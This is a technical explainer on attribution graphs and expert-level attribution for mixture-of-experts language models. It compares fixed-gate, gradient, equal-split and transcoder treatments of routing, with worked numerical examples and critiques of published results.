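The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder. Features in an ordinary transcoder add to the output of one feed-forward layer. A cross-layer feature reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the output of that feed-forward layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream that layer $\ell$ reads, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the reconstruction $\hat{y}^\ell$ of the layer's output are

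$$a^{\ell} = \phi\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

Models often amplify the same information over many layers. Ordinary transcoders need a separate feature for each of these layers, but a single cross-layer feature can cover them all, which makes the graph smaller.

Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders on an 18-layer research model, with up to 10 million features, and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million. When the largest transcoder replaced all the research model's feed-forward layers, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than ordinary text, because they included only those that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. Even so, a replacement that disagrees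 with the original this often is a poor guide to what the original did on a particular prompt.

They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. Unlike the full replacement, it keeps the attention patterns (the weights with which each token draws on earlier tokens) and the divisors in the normalisation layers at their values from the original run. It also adds back the transcoder's error, $y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$, as a constant at every layer and token. With these changes, every activation and logit matches the original model exactly on that prompt, and the only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold $\phi$ that decides whether each feature is active.

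### Edges between features

An edge runs from a source $s$, such as a feature that is active on the token "Dallas", to a target $t$, such as a feature on a later token or the logit of "Austin". Its weight is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^{\top} J_\ell\, d_s^{\,\ell}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the decoder vector it adds to the output of layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder direction. The matrix $J_\ell$ carries a vector from the source's token at layer $\ell$ to the target's token at the target's layer $\ell_t$, with everything nonlinear frozen. It is a sum over paths. At each step, a path either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by a frozen attention weight and the head's fixed matrix. No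 path passes through another feed-forward layer, because the graph represents influence through such a layer as separate edges into and out of its features.

Suppose a feature has an activation of 3, and an attention head moves its output to the target's token with an attention weight of 0.4. Before scaling by the activation and attention weight, the moved vector has an inner product of 0.5 with the target's encoder direction. If no other path connects the two features, the edge weight is 3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. If an edit elsewhere in the prompt lowered the attention weight to 0.1, the feature's actual contribution would fall to 0.15, but the edge weight in the frozen graph would still be 0.6.

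*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library for building attribution graphs, computes all the edges into a target with one backward pass, so the amount of computation grows with the number of targets. The pass starts from the target's encoder direction, and the code blocks gradients through the attention patterns, the normalisation divisors and the outputs of earlier feed-forward layers. By default, the library traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if they cover 95 per cent of the probability.

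### In what sense the graph is exact

The frozen model is linear between features, so the weights of the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}.$$

This is exact for the prompt on which the researcher built the graph, and the local replacement model's logits also match the original's exactly on that prompt. The two models may still work in different ways. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

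Even a transcoder whose decoder weights were all zero would match the original model's logits exactly, because the error nodes would supply the whole output of every feed-forward layer. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph does not show where their contribution came from. The replacement score is a better measure of quality. It is the share of influence that travels from the prompt's tokens to the output through features instead of entering at error nodes. Shabalin and Piotrowski found median scores between 0.40 and 0.66 for nine transcoders of dense models, so error nodes accounted for at least a third of the influence in a typical graph.

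The full graph is too large to read, because even a short prompt can have millions of edges. The pruning algorithm takes the absolute value of each edge weight and divides it by the total entering the same target. If $\bar{A}$ is the resulting matrix, the influence along paths of every length is

$$\bar{A} + \bar{A}^2 + \bar{A}^3 + \dots = (I - \bar{A})^{-1} - I.$$

For example, if a logit receives an edge of 3 from one feature and −1 from another, the features' direct influences are 0.75 and 0.25. If an error node supplies half of the stronger feature's input, the error node's influence is 0.375. The algorithm weights each output token by its probability, ranks the nodes by influence, and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80 per cent of the total. It then prunes the edges, keeping those that account for about 98 per cent of the remaining influence. Pruning leaves about one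 edge in 500. Because the algorithm ignores signs, it ranks two large effects as important even if they cancel each other.

Pruning also discards anything that matters only through a frozen quantity. One of Ameisen and colleagues' test prompts asks for the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group". In the graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer. They suspect it works mainly by changing the attention patterns, which the graph holds fixed. In an MoE model with fixed gates, a feature that matters only because it changes the router's choice would disappear from the graph for the same reason.

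### Four treatments of one product

Suppose an expert would add 4 to the logit difference at full weight, but its gate weight is 0.5, so it adds 2. The gate weight is proportional to an input $a$, and the expert's output is proportional to a different input $b$. How much of the 2 should we attribute to each input?

With the gate fixed, the 0.5 is a constant and the contribution is linear in the expert's output, so $b$ gets the full 2 and $a$ gets nothing. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026) uses a formula of this kind to trace an MoE model's predictions to neurons, multiplying each neuron's activation by the gate weight of its expert. *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) likewise estimates the effect of removing an expert by subtracting its gate-weighted output from the layer's output, leaving the other gate weights unchanged.

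When the expert set is fixed, the gate weights can still change, as they do in ordinary backpropagation. Multiplying each input by its gradient credits $a$ with 0.5 × 4 = 2 and $b$ with 4 × 0.5 = 2. The total of 4 is twice the expert's actual contribution of 2, because the method counts the product once for each of its two factors.

An equal split gives 1 to each input, so the credits add up to 2. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives the same split, because the gradient of a product grows linearly along the path, so its average is half its final value. Nguyen's experiment with replayed expert sets therefore divided the credit for such products differently from gradient times input, although both let the gate weights change.

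The fourth option is to train one transcoder to imitate the whole MoE layer, which removes the product from the graph. A transcoder feature takes a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ as input, so the credit that $a$ and $b$ receive depends on the learned weights. For example, a feature might receive 0.5 from $a$ and 1.5 from $b$. Any part of the output that the features miss goes to an error node.

| Treatment | Credit to $a$ | Credit to $b$ | Total |
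|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gate | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Fixed expert set, gradient times input | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Equal split | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One transcoder for the whole layer | depends on training | depends on training | 2, including any error |

Setting $a$, $b$ or both to zero lowers the contribution by 2. Gradient times input correctly predicts the effect of removing either input alone, but it predicts a fall of 4 when both are removed. The equal split correctly predicts the effect of removing both, but it predicts a fall of only 1 when either is removed alone. The fixed gate gives the correct prediction for removing $b$ or both, but it predicts no effect from removing $a$. No pair of credits can be right in all three cases, because each input's effect depends on the other input's value.

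A fixed gate therefore suits an attribution graph if the question is how the chosen experts produced the output, given the weights they received. It also keeps the graph's edges exact. If a feature belongs to expert $i$, its edge is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_i\,e_t^{\top} J\,d_s,$$

which differs from the edge in a dense model with ordinary transcoders only by the constant gate weight $w_i$. In Gemma 4, which normalises the sum of the routed experts' outputs, the researcher must freeze that divisor too. With differentiable gate weights, the layer's output is no longer linear in the earlier features, so the edges describe only small changes and their weights need not add up to the target's input.

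### Gradients through a softmax router

The assumption that the gate weight is proportional to its input made the example simple, but a softmax router does not work that way. Suppose the router has no bias term, its weights add up to 1 over the chosen experts, and expert $i$ would add $c_i$ to the logit difference at full weight. If we replay the expert set and multiply the router's input by the gradient through the gate weights, the total credit is

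$$\sum_i w_i\,c_i\,(s_i - \bar{s}), \qquad \bar{s} = \sum_j w_j s_j.$$

The router's input gets credit equal to the covariance between the experts' scores and their contributions, weighted by the gate weights. With two experts, this credit is $w_1 w_2 (s_1 - s_2)(c_1 - c_2)$. If the scores are 1.5 and 0.5 and the contributions are 3 and −1, the gate weights are 0.73 and 0.27 and the layer adds 1.92 to the logit difference. The experts' outputs get 1.92 of credit and the router's input gets another 0.79, for a total of 2.71.

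The router's credit is zero if all the chosen experts contribute equally, if their scores are equal, or if only one expert runs. With only one expert, the router's input gets no credit even if the choice of expert determines the whole answer, as in the earlier top-1 example. Letting the gate weights vary therefore measures the effect of the chosen experts' relative weights but, like fixing the gate, leaves out the effect of choosing those experts.

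### Relevance patching

Attribution patching can be inaccurate even in dense models, which is why many neuron-level graphs use a different backward pass. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), short for relevance patching, replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older technique starts from the output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, using rules designed to preserve the total. RelP does not change the forward pass, so all activations and logits stay the same, but it treats some quantities as constants in the backward pass.

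| Part of the model | What the backward pass treats as constant |
|---|---|
| Normalisation layer | the divisor |
| Activation function | the ratio of its output to its input |
| Attention | the attention weights |
| Product of two factors | half of the product |

Doubling a vector does not change its normalised version, so ordinary gradient times input gives a total credit of almost zero across a normalisation layer, however important the vector is. The rule for normalisation restores the credit by treating the divisor as a constant. Under the rule for products, $xy$ becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}xy$ plus a constant that also equals $\tfrac{1}{2}xy$. The value stays the same but the gradients halve, which gives the equal split from the example above.

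Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the predictions with real patching on 100 pairs of prompts that differ in which person is which, from the kind of name-completion task that Zhang and Wang also used. For feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. Both methods take two forward passes and one backward pass. These results come from eight dense models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, so they don't show how well any rule for a router would work.

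### Which rule applies to the router

Two of RelP's rules could apply to a gate weight, and they give different attributions. The first treats attention weights as constants in the backward pass. It could extend to gate weights, which are also softmax outputs that multiply vectors computed elsewhere. The rule for products could also apply, because the layer multiplies each gate weight by an expert's output. That rule would assign half the credit to the router.

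Holding the gate weights constant gives each neuron in a routed expert its full contribution, while the equal split gives it half. The shared expert in Gemma 4 has no gate weight, so its neurons keep their full contribution in both cases. The equal split would therefore make the routed experts look half as important relative to the shared one.

Shabalin and Piotrowski built RelP graphs for Gemma 4 26B A4B on 23 short prompts covering code, arithmetic, factual recall and other tasks. They found that routed experts received less influence than the shared expert in most layers, and suggest that the graph's formulation might be partly responsible. An equal split at the router could reduce the routed experts' influence, but their description of the experiment gives no separate rule for the router, so it is unclear which convention produced the scores.

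Another weakness of the equal split in MoE models is that the result depends on how the code groups its multiplications. Inside an expert, a neuron's activation is a product of two factors, and the gate weight is a third. If the code multiplies the two neuron factors first and the gate weight last, the equal split gives the gate weight half of the credit and each neuron factor a quarter. Multiplying in another order would change these shares without changing the model's output. Integrated gradients from zero would give each factor a third.

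The equal split predates RelP. Achtibat and colleagues introduced AttnLRP in 2024 and tested it on models including Mixtral 8x7B, an early open-weight MoE model. *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes Mixtral's 32 layers, each of which runs 2 of 8 experts with gate weights that add up to 1 over the chosen pair. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that AttnLRP, unlike RelP, sends credit through the attention weights. AttnLRP gives each factor of a product half the credit, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax. If the same rules governed Mixtral's router, the gate weight and the expert output would each get half the credit for their product.

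The softmax step does not preserve the total credit. A softmax produces nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero. For example, a router that runs two experts gives each a weight of 0.5 when both scores are zero. AttnLRP therefore treats part of the output as a constant that no input produced, so in the earlier example, the gate's credit of 1 could stop at the softmax before reaching $a$.

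Published work has no standard rule for the router. Studies of expert pruning and neuron attribution have used fixed gates, Nguyen replayed the expert sets but let the gate weights vary, and relevance methods have a general rule for products that researchers may choose to extend to the router. Anyone who reports an attribution graph for an MoE model should state which convention it uses.

### Neurons as nodes

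Using neurons as nodes avoids training transcoders, which saves a lot of work for an MoE model. One transcoder per expert would mean training 256 × 40 = 10,240 of them for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the rarely used experts would provide little training data.

This approach comes mainly from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). According to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026), that paper found that circuits of neurons can be as sparse and as faithful to the model as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features, at least for subject-verb agreement.

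Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, a system that describes such graphs automatically, set out the procedure. They run the model normally and add up the logits of the five most likely next tokens to get a target. They then run RelP's backward pass from the target and give each neuron the score

$$\alpha = m \cdot \frac{\partial\,\text{target}}{\partial m},$$

where $m$ is the neuron's activation and the derivative follows RelP's rules. The graph keeps the neurons whose score exceeds 0.5 per cent of the target. A similar calculation gives the edges between them. The method has no reconstruction error, because the neurons are the model's own, though the threshold discards many small contributions.

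On questions about state capitals, such as the one about Dallas, ADAG automatically grouped neurons of the dense model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct into clusters for Dallas, capitals, Texas, and saying "Austin". Earlier studies had found similar steps by hand. ADAG also generated descriptions of what activates each cluster. Arora and colleagues scored a description by how well another model could use it to predict the cluster's attributions. The automatic descriptions scored 0.77 on average, compared with 0.78 for descriptions written by people.

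Neuron graphs have to cope with the product inside each neuron. For a gated neuron with projections $g$ and $u$, the activation is roughly $gu$ when $g$ is large, and

$$gu = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\big].$$

A strongly positive activation therefore means that the input points along the sum of the two projections' directions, and a strongly negative one means that it points along their difference. So Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two features, one for each sign, each with a single input direction.

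Shilov and colleagues found that small groups of neurons can do the same job on many prompts. In the dense model Llama-3.1-8B, six neurons in six layers promote words that start with a vowel after "an". The researchers used KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, to measure the effect of removing neurons. On prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons produced a median divergence of 4.99. Those layers contain 86,016 neurons, but keeping only the six and four others there that rank among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts produced a median of 0.053. Removing any one of the six neurons barely changed the output, so a graph can correctly include a neuron whose individual removal has little effect.

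Such clean groups are still uncommon. In ordinary text, groups of up to 128 neurons explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3 per cent of prompts. The evidence for MoE models is more limited but encouraging. Shilov and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tigges and colleagues that found sparse neuron computation in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons in MoE models respond to fewer unrelated concepts than neurons in dense models.

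### One transcoder for the whole layer

A graph built with a whole-layer transcoder contains neither a router nor experts, so credit doesn't have to be divided between them. A transcoder feature's encoder direction can respond both to the inputs that make the router pick an expert and to the inputs that the expert processes. Earlier features that influence the choice can therefore get credit they would not get if the gate were held fixed, but the graph does not show whether that credit comes from influencing the choice or from supplying the expert's input.

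The transcoder also has to approximate the routing rule, which it cannot represent exactly. A neuron in a routed expert affects the output only if that expert's score is among the top $k$. A single transcoder feature applies one threshold to one weighted sum of the input. It can represent the boundary where two experts' scores are equal, because that boundary is linear, but the boundary affects routing only where the two experts are tied for $k$th place. The transcoder has to combine several features to approximate this, or leave the difference to an error node.

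Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of this kind on layer 26 of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, which has 131,584 neurons, including those of its shared expert. A typical transcoder for a model of this size has 262,144 features, or about two per neuron, one for each sign. Only 15.8 per cent of the features closely matched a neuron, and those features covered 25.6 per cent of the layer's neurons. Initializing the transcoder with the neurons' weights raised these figures to 30.7 and 44.0 per cent.

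A missing match does not by itself mean that routing caused the difference. In a related experiment on a dense layer, a gated network with the same width and architecture as the original recovered only 72.6 per cent of the original's neurons. The transcoders keep 32 features active per token, while the MoE layer runs thousands of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that unless transcoders have far more features than the layer has neurons, they will offer little over a gated network trained to imitate the layer.

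The circuit-tracer library appears to use a whole-layer transcoder for gpt-oss-20b. The PyPI page for version 0.5.0, which was published from a fork of the project, lists a cross-layer transcoder for gpt-oss-20b in the same table as transcoders for dense models and describes all of them as transcoders for feed-forward layers. It does not mention experts, gate weights or a fixed expert set. The feed-forward layer in gpt-oss-20b is the MoE layer, so the transcoder presumably imitates the combined output of the four experts that run on each token. This is an inference from the library's general design, since the page does not describe the transcoder's training.

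If the inference is right, the graph of a gpt-oss-20b prompt looks like that of a dense model. The effects of routing are spread over the features and the error nodes, and no edge shows which experts ran, so a researcher who wanted to know would have to record the router's choices separately. The *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025) page on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, offers a different kind of tool, sparse autoencoders for the residual stream. These describe what the model represents at a layer but do not imitate the MoE layer's computation.

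### Frozen attention and frozen routing

Freezing the router resembles freezing attention, which circuit tracing already does. In both cases, the graph shows what happened after a decision but not why it was made, and it becomes unreliable if an edit changes the decision. Ameisen and colleagues warn that if a researcher also freezes attention during an intervention, a direct edge is almost guaranteed to pass the test, because the test repeats the assumption behind the edge. Replaying the expert sets during a test has the same weakness. Xu and colleagues instead compare predictions with what happens when the router chooses experts normally.

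An attention head applies a softmax over all the earlier tokens it can see, so every source gets some weight, however small. Suppose a head scores four sources 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0. Their weights are 0.57, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.03, and the frozen graph can contain an edge from each of them. With the same scores, the made-up MoE layer gives its first two experts weights of 0.73 and 0.27 and the other two zero weight. The third expert scored almost as high as the second, but it has no features, neurons or edges in the graph.

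The difference also affects gradients. In attention, the gradient with respect to the attention weights depends on what every source token would contribute, so it can show that attending more to a neglected token would change the answer. The model has already computed that token's contribution, so a researcher can read it without another run. A router's gradient contains no information about an idle expert's output, because the model never computed that output. *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth* (2026) describes this as the purpose of the design, since inactive experts use no computation.

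An attention head becomes linear when its pattern is frozen, since it then only adds up fixed transformations of its sources, but an MoE layer with a frozen gate is still nonlinear. Each expert has its own activation function, so the researcher needs neurons or transcoder features as well. The frozen run also doesn't show whether another expert would have changed the answer. To find out what the idle experts in one layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would have produced, a researcher would have to run 248 of them on each token, 31 times as many as the model ran.

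## Dividing a layer's contribution among its experts

An attribution graph for an MoE model can contain thousands of neurons, so researchers often start at a coarser level by asking how much each expert contributed. After a run, the gate weights are known, and the layer's output is the sum of the experts' outputs multiplied by those weights. Any linear measurement of that output therefore divides exactly among the experts that ran.

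### Linear readings of a layer's output

A linear reading multiplies the layer's output $y$ by a fixed vector $r$, entry by entry, and adds up the results. For an MoE layer with a shared expert,

$$r\cdot y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}(x)} w_i\,\big(r\cdot E_i(x)\big) + g_{\text{sh}}\,\big(r\cdot E_{\text{sh}}(x)\big).$$

Each term is one expert's contribution, and the terms add up exactly to the reading. The decomposition treats the gate weights as constants, as an attribution graph does with its fixed gate. In Gemma 4, it also treats the divisor of the routed mixture as a constant.

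Direct logit attribution chooses $r$ so that the reading is a part of a logit. The linear map that produces the logits, called the unembedding matrix, holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Let $u$ be the vector for one token minus the vector for its rival, and let $\sigma$ be the divisor in the normalisation just before this map. The logit difference is then

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,u\cdot\Big(h_0 + \sum_b (a_b + f_b)\Big),$$

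where $h_0$ is the token's embedding and $a_b$ and $f_b$ are the attention and feed-forward outputs of block $b$. Expert $i$ in one of these blocks contributes $w_i\,u\cdot E_i(x)/\sigma$.

A made-up layer that runs three experts, each with a two-entry output, shows how the split works. The gate weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the outputs are (2, 2), (10, 0) and (−5, 5). The reading direction for the logit difference, with the final divisor included, is (1, 1). A sparse autoencoder feature reads the layer's output with the encoder direction (−1, 2).

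| Expert | Gate weight | Weighted output | Contribution to the logit difference | Contribution to the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | (3, 0) | 3 | −3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | (−1, 1) | 0 | 3 |
| Whole layer | 1 | (3, 2) | 5 | 1 |

Expert 2 contributes most to the logit difference but reduces the feature's activation. Expert 3 adds nothing to the logit difference but is the main reason the feature is active. Expert 1 has the largest gate weight but is not the top contributor to either. An expert's contribution therefore depends on which quantity is measured.

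The split is no longer exact when the quantity of interest is nonlinear in the layer's output. For example, a gated neuron in a later layer multiplies two projections of the residual stream, $g$ and $u$. Each projection splits over the earlier experts, but their product does not. If one expert adds 2 to $g$ and 1 to $u$, and another adds 1 to $g$ and 3 to $u$, the product is 3 × 4 = 12. The experts' own products are 2 and 3, and the remaining 7 comes from multiplying one expert's contribution to $g$ by the other's contribution to $u$.

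### Splitting a feature over the experts

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, applied the exact split to Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128 experts in each layer and has no shared expert. They trained a sparse autoencoder with about a million features on the output of each of three MoE layers: 4, 30 and 46 of the model's 48. If a feature has encoder direction $e$ and bias $b$, its value before the activation function is

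$$e\cdot y + b = b + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}(x)} w_i\,\big(e\cdot E_i(x)\big).$$

A whole-layer transcoder does not allow this split, because its features read the layer's input, which the layer's own experts have not yet changed.

To compare experts, Zhuo and colleagues kept only the positive contributions and divided each by their total. They dropped the negative ones because a strongly negative contribution usually leaves the feature inactive, so the data would include only the weaker cases. These shares are convenient, but they leave out the experts that lowered the feature. In the made-up layer, expert 3 would get 75 per cent of the feature and expert 1 the other 25 per cent. Expert 2 would get nothing, although it lowered the feature as much as expert 3 raised it.

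They then ranked the eight experts on each token by gate weight, ranked them again by their share of each active feature, and averaged the values at each rank over 1.5 billion tokens. These are the results for layer 30:

| Rank among the eight experts | Average gate weight | Average share of a feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.231 | 0.512 |
| 2nd | 0.169 | 0.185 |
| 3rd | 0.137 | 0.115 |
| 8th | 0.074 | 0.005 |

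One expert thus supplies about half of a typical feature's positive input, far more than we would expect from the gate weights alone. Dropping the negative contributions explains little of this gap, because it removed only 1.3 of the eight experts on average at this layer.

Some of the steepness would appear even if no expert favoured any feature. If eight equally weighted experts made random contributions drawn from an exponential distribution, the largest would average 34 per cent of the total. The ranking also doesn't show whether the same expert contributes most each time a feature is active.

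In a second measurement, Zhuo and colleagues averaged each expert's share of a feature over the whole corpus, rescaled the averages to add up to 1, and counted an expert as dominating the feature if its rescaled average was at least 0.2. Depending on the layer, 57 to 62 per cent of features had exactly one dominating expert, and 85 to 93 per cent had one or two. Random variation would mostly cancel in these averages, so this is better evidence that particular experts drive particular features.

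The threshold is low, however, so an expert can dominate a feature while supplying only a fifth of it. A feature could also pass the test without any special match to an expert if its tokens always give the same expert the highest gate weight, because the average top gate weight at layer 30 is already 0.231.

The exact split applies to each feature, but the features do not capture the whole layer. The autoencoders left 12.6 per cent of the variance in the layer's output unexplained at layer 4, 25.1 per cent at layer 30 and 7.6 per cent at layer 46. They also keep only the 100 strongest features on each token, so whether a feature counts as active depends on the other features. An expert can push a feature out of the top 100 by strengthening others.

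In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that in DeepSeekMoE, which runs 6 of 64 routed experts, the five experts other than the one with the highest gate weight contribute very little. They base this on comparing, at each layer, the residual stream plus the top expert's output with the residual stream plus the output of all six. The cosine similarity between the two reached 0.95 in some layers.

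The cosine is weak evidence for this because both vectors contain the residual stream. If the stream has length 10 and the two outputs each have length 2 and are perpendicular to the stream and to each other, the cosine is 100/104, or 0.96. Two unrelated outputs could therefore have a cosine as high as the best layers did. Running the model with one routed expert per layer is a better test, and doing so raised perplexity by 5 per cent.

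### Direct logit attribution for single experts

*The Expert Strikes Back* used direct logit attribution to check automatically written descriptions of experts. To find text on which an expert mattered, the researchers scored each token by the length of the vector the expert adds to the residual stream, $w_i\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$. They argue that a high gate weight is not enough to identify such text, because an expert can be selected and still output a vector near zero. A language model then wrote a one-sentence description from the 20 highest-scoring passages and the tokens the expert promoted most.

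To test a description, they generated new sentences, each with a trigger word, on which the expert should run, and a target word, whose logit it should raise. In a sentence ending "the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should run on "the" and raise the logit of "room". They tested ten random experts in each of layers 4, 9 and 14 of OLMoE, with 20 sentences per expert, and ranked all 64 experts in the layer by their contribution to the target word's logit.

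In most cases, the expert was either the top contributor or among the top eight. Ranking in the top eight shows little more than that the expert ran. OLMoE runs only eight experts per token and the other 56 contribute exactly zero, so any expert that ran and raised the target's score would rank in the top eight. Ranking first is much better evidence that the description fits.

The researchers also tested each expert on sentences written for other experts, and it did not run in 80 per cent of these cases. This is close to chance, since a randomly chosen expert would be idle on 87.5 per cent of tokens. The 80 per cent figure is useful mainly as a contrast with the sentences written for that expert, on which the router consistently selected it.

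The paper presents this as causal evidence, but the researchers did not intervene on the model. They measured a part of the logit that the expert had already supplied. The descriptions were also based partly on the tokens each expert promoted, so the test mostly shows that an expert promotes similar tokens in new sentences. The result for layer 4 is harder to interpret than the others because 11 more layers follow it, and the paper notes that reading early layers directly as output tokens is noisy.

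### Selection frequency

Many studies describe an expert by how often the router selects it on a certain kind of text. This measure counts all eight chosen experts equally, but Zhuo and colleagues found that in layer 30 the top contributor to a feature supplied about 100 times as much as the eighth.

The two measures can also suggest different roles for the same expert. Zhuo and colleagues weighted the tokens sent to expert 72 by its gate weights and found mostly function words such as "the" and "of". But the features that the expert dominated concerned algorithms, exercise and health. One was active only on the "<=" in the loop condition of a binary search. A token count would include the symbol but not the context that made the expert's output useful.

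Weighting each selection by its gate weight corrects only part of the problem, since it ignores the size and direction of the expert's output. The length score from *The Expert Strikes Back* includes the size but not the direction. In the made-up layer, experts 1 and 3 add vectors of equal length, but one contributes 2 to the logit difference and the other contributes nothing.

### Scores based on log-probability

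Another group of studies measures how much an expert's neurons raise the probability of the correct answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, adapted a method for dense models by including the gate weight. If $h$ is the residual stream just before the MoE layer and $v$ is a neuron's output in expert $i$, the score for the answer token $t$ is

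$$I(v) = \log p(t \mid h + w_i v) - \log p(t \mid h).$$

Here $p(t \mid h)$ is the probability that the model would give the answer if it converted the vector $h$ directly into a prediction, skipping all later layers.

These scores do not add up as linear contributions do, because the logarithm of a probability levels off as the probability approaches 1. Suppose only two tokens are possible and both are equally likely before the layer. An expert that raises the logit difference by 2 raises the log-probability by 0.57. Two such experts together raise it by 0.67, less than the 1.13 their separate scores add up to. When the answer starts out very unlikely, the scores are nearly additive.

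Li and colleagues compared three MoE models with three dense ones on questions about facts and relations. They added up the gains from all the feed-forward layers and divided by the number of layers.

| Model | Type | Layers | Total feed-forward gain | Gain per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | MoE | 24 | 7.36 | 0.307 |
| OLMoE | MoE | 16 | 4.98 | 0.311 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | MoE | 32 | 6.79 | 0.212 |
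| Qwen1.5-7B | dense | 32 | 6.49 | 0.203 |
| Llama-7B | dense | 32 | 5.16 | 0.161 |
| Mistral-7B | dense | 32 | 6.74 | 0.211 |

The paper reports 31 per cent higher efficiency per layer for MoE models, but the evidence in the table is weaker than this figure suggests. OLMoE has the highest gain per layer but the lowest total gain, so its per-layer score reflects its small number of layers. Mixtral and Mistral have the same number of layers and nearly identical scores.

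Li and colleagues also found that layers 20 to 24 of Qwen1.5-MoE supplied 50.4 per cent of the gain, while layers 1 to 13 supplied 6.1 per cent. They interpret this as early layers screening experts and late layers refining the answer. But the score would favour late layers even if this interpretation were wrong, because it counts only information the model could already turn into a next-token prediction. An early expert that identifies "Canada" as a country may be essential to producing "Ottawa" and still score close to zero.

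*Deconstructing Pre-training* applied the same rule to checkpoints of OLMoE, spanning 1.2 million training steps, and of the dense model OLMo-7B, spanning 600,000. The researchers scored every neuron in each checkpoint on 906 facts and relations and compared the scores with those from the previous checkpoint. The 1 per cent of neurons with the largest increases accounted for 48.9 per cent of the total increase in OLMoE and 26.4 per cent in OLMo. The set of top-scoring neurons was also more stable in OLMoE. By the end of training, the sets from consecutive checkpoints overlapped by 44.2 per cent (shared neurons as a fraction of all those in either set), compared with 4.9 per cent in OLMo.

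Routing alone could explain part of the difference in concentration. OLMoE runs one eighth of its neurons on each token, and the rest score zero. On a single token, the top 1 per cent of all its neurons is therefore the top 8 per cent of those that ran, whereas every neuron in OLMo runs. The effect is smaller over 906 examples because together they use more of the experts. As the paper acknowledges, the two models were also trained on different mixtures of text, with more code and mathematics in OLMoE's.

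### Concentration in attribution graphs

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how an attribution graph's influence is spread over experts. They used their neuron graphs for Gemma 4 26B A4B on 23 short prompts and added up the influence of the neurons in each expert, layer by layer. They summarised the result with the Gini index, which is 0 if all experts have equal influence and close to 1 if one expert has nearly all of it. For influences $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it is

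$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n\sum_i x_i}.$$

The index averaged 0.92. Routing makes a high value likely, since most experts never run on a short prompt. To account for this, Shabalin and Piotrowski divided each neuron's influence evenly among the eight experts active on its token, recalculated the index, and got 0.62. Among layers with at least 20 routed neurons in every graph, the corresponding values were 0.88 and 0.55. If $m$ of $n$ experts share the influence equally and the rest have none, the index is $1 - m/n$. With 128 experts, 0.62 therefore corresponds to about 49 experts sharing the influence equally, and 0.92 to about 10.

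The two most influential routed experts in a layer held over half of its routed influence. Shabalin and Piotrowski also inspected a few graphs for two Qwen models by hand and found that many layers had one dominant expert, whose neurons had similar themes. This agrees with Zhuo and colleagues' result, though the two measurements differ. Influence ignores signs, so an expert whose neurons add 3 and −3 to the same target has a large influence but an exact contribution of zero.

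Pruning may also exaggerate the concentration. It removes weak neurons first, so experts whose contributions consist of many small parts lose influence. In layers 25 to 29, it removed every routed neuron. The even-sharing comparison does not correct for pruning, since it redistributes only the influence of the surviving neurons.

In most layers, the shared expert received more influence than all the routed experts together, although the routed experts contain most of the neurons that run on a token. Gemma 4's shared expert has 2,112 neurons and each routed expert has 704, so the eight routed experts account for 5,632 of the 7,744 neurons that run, or 73 per cent. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that the graphs' formulation may be flawed or that the routed experts may matter less in some layers.

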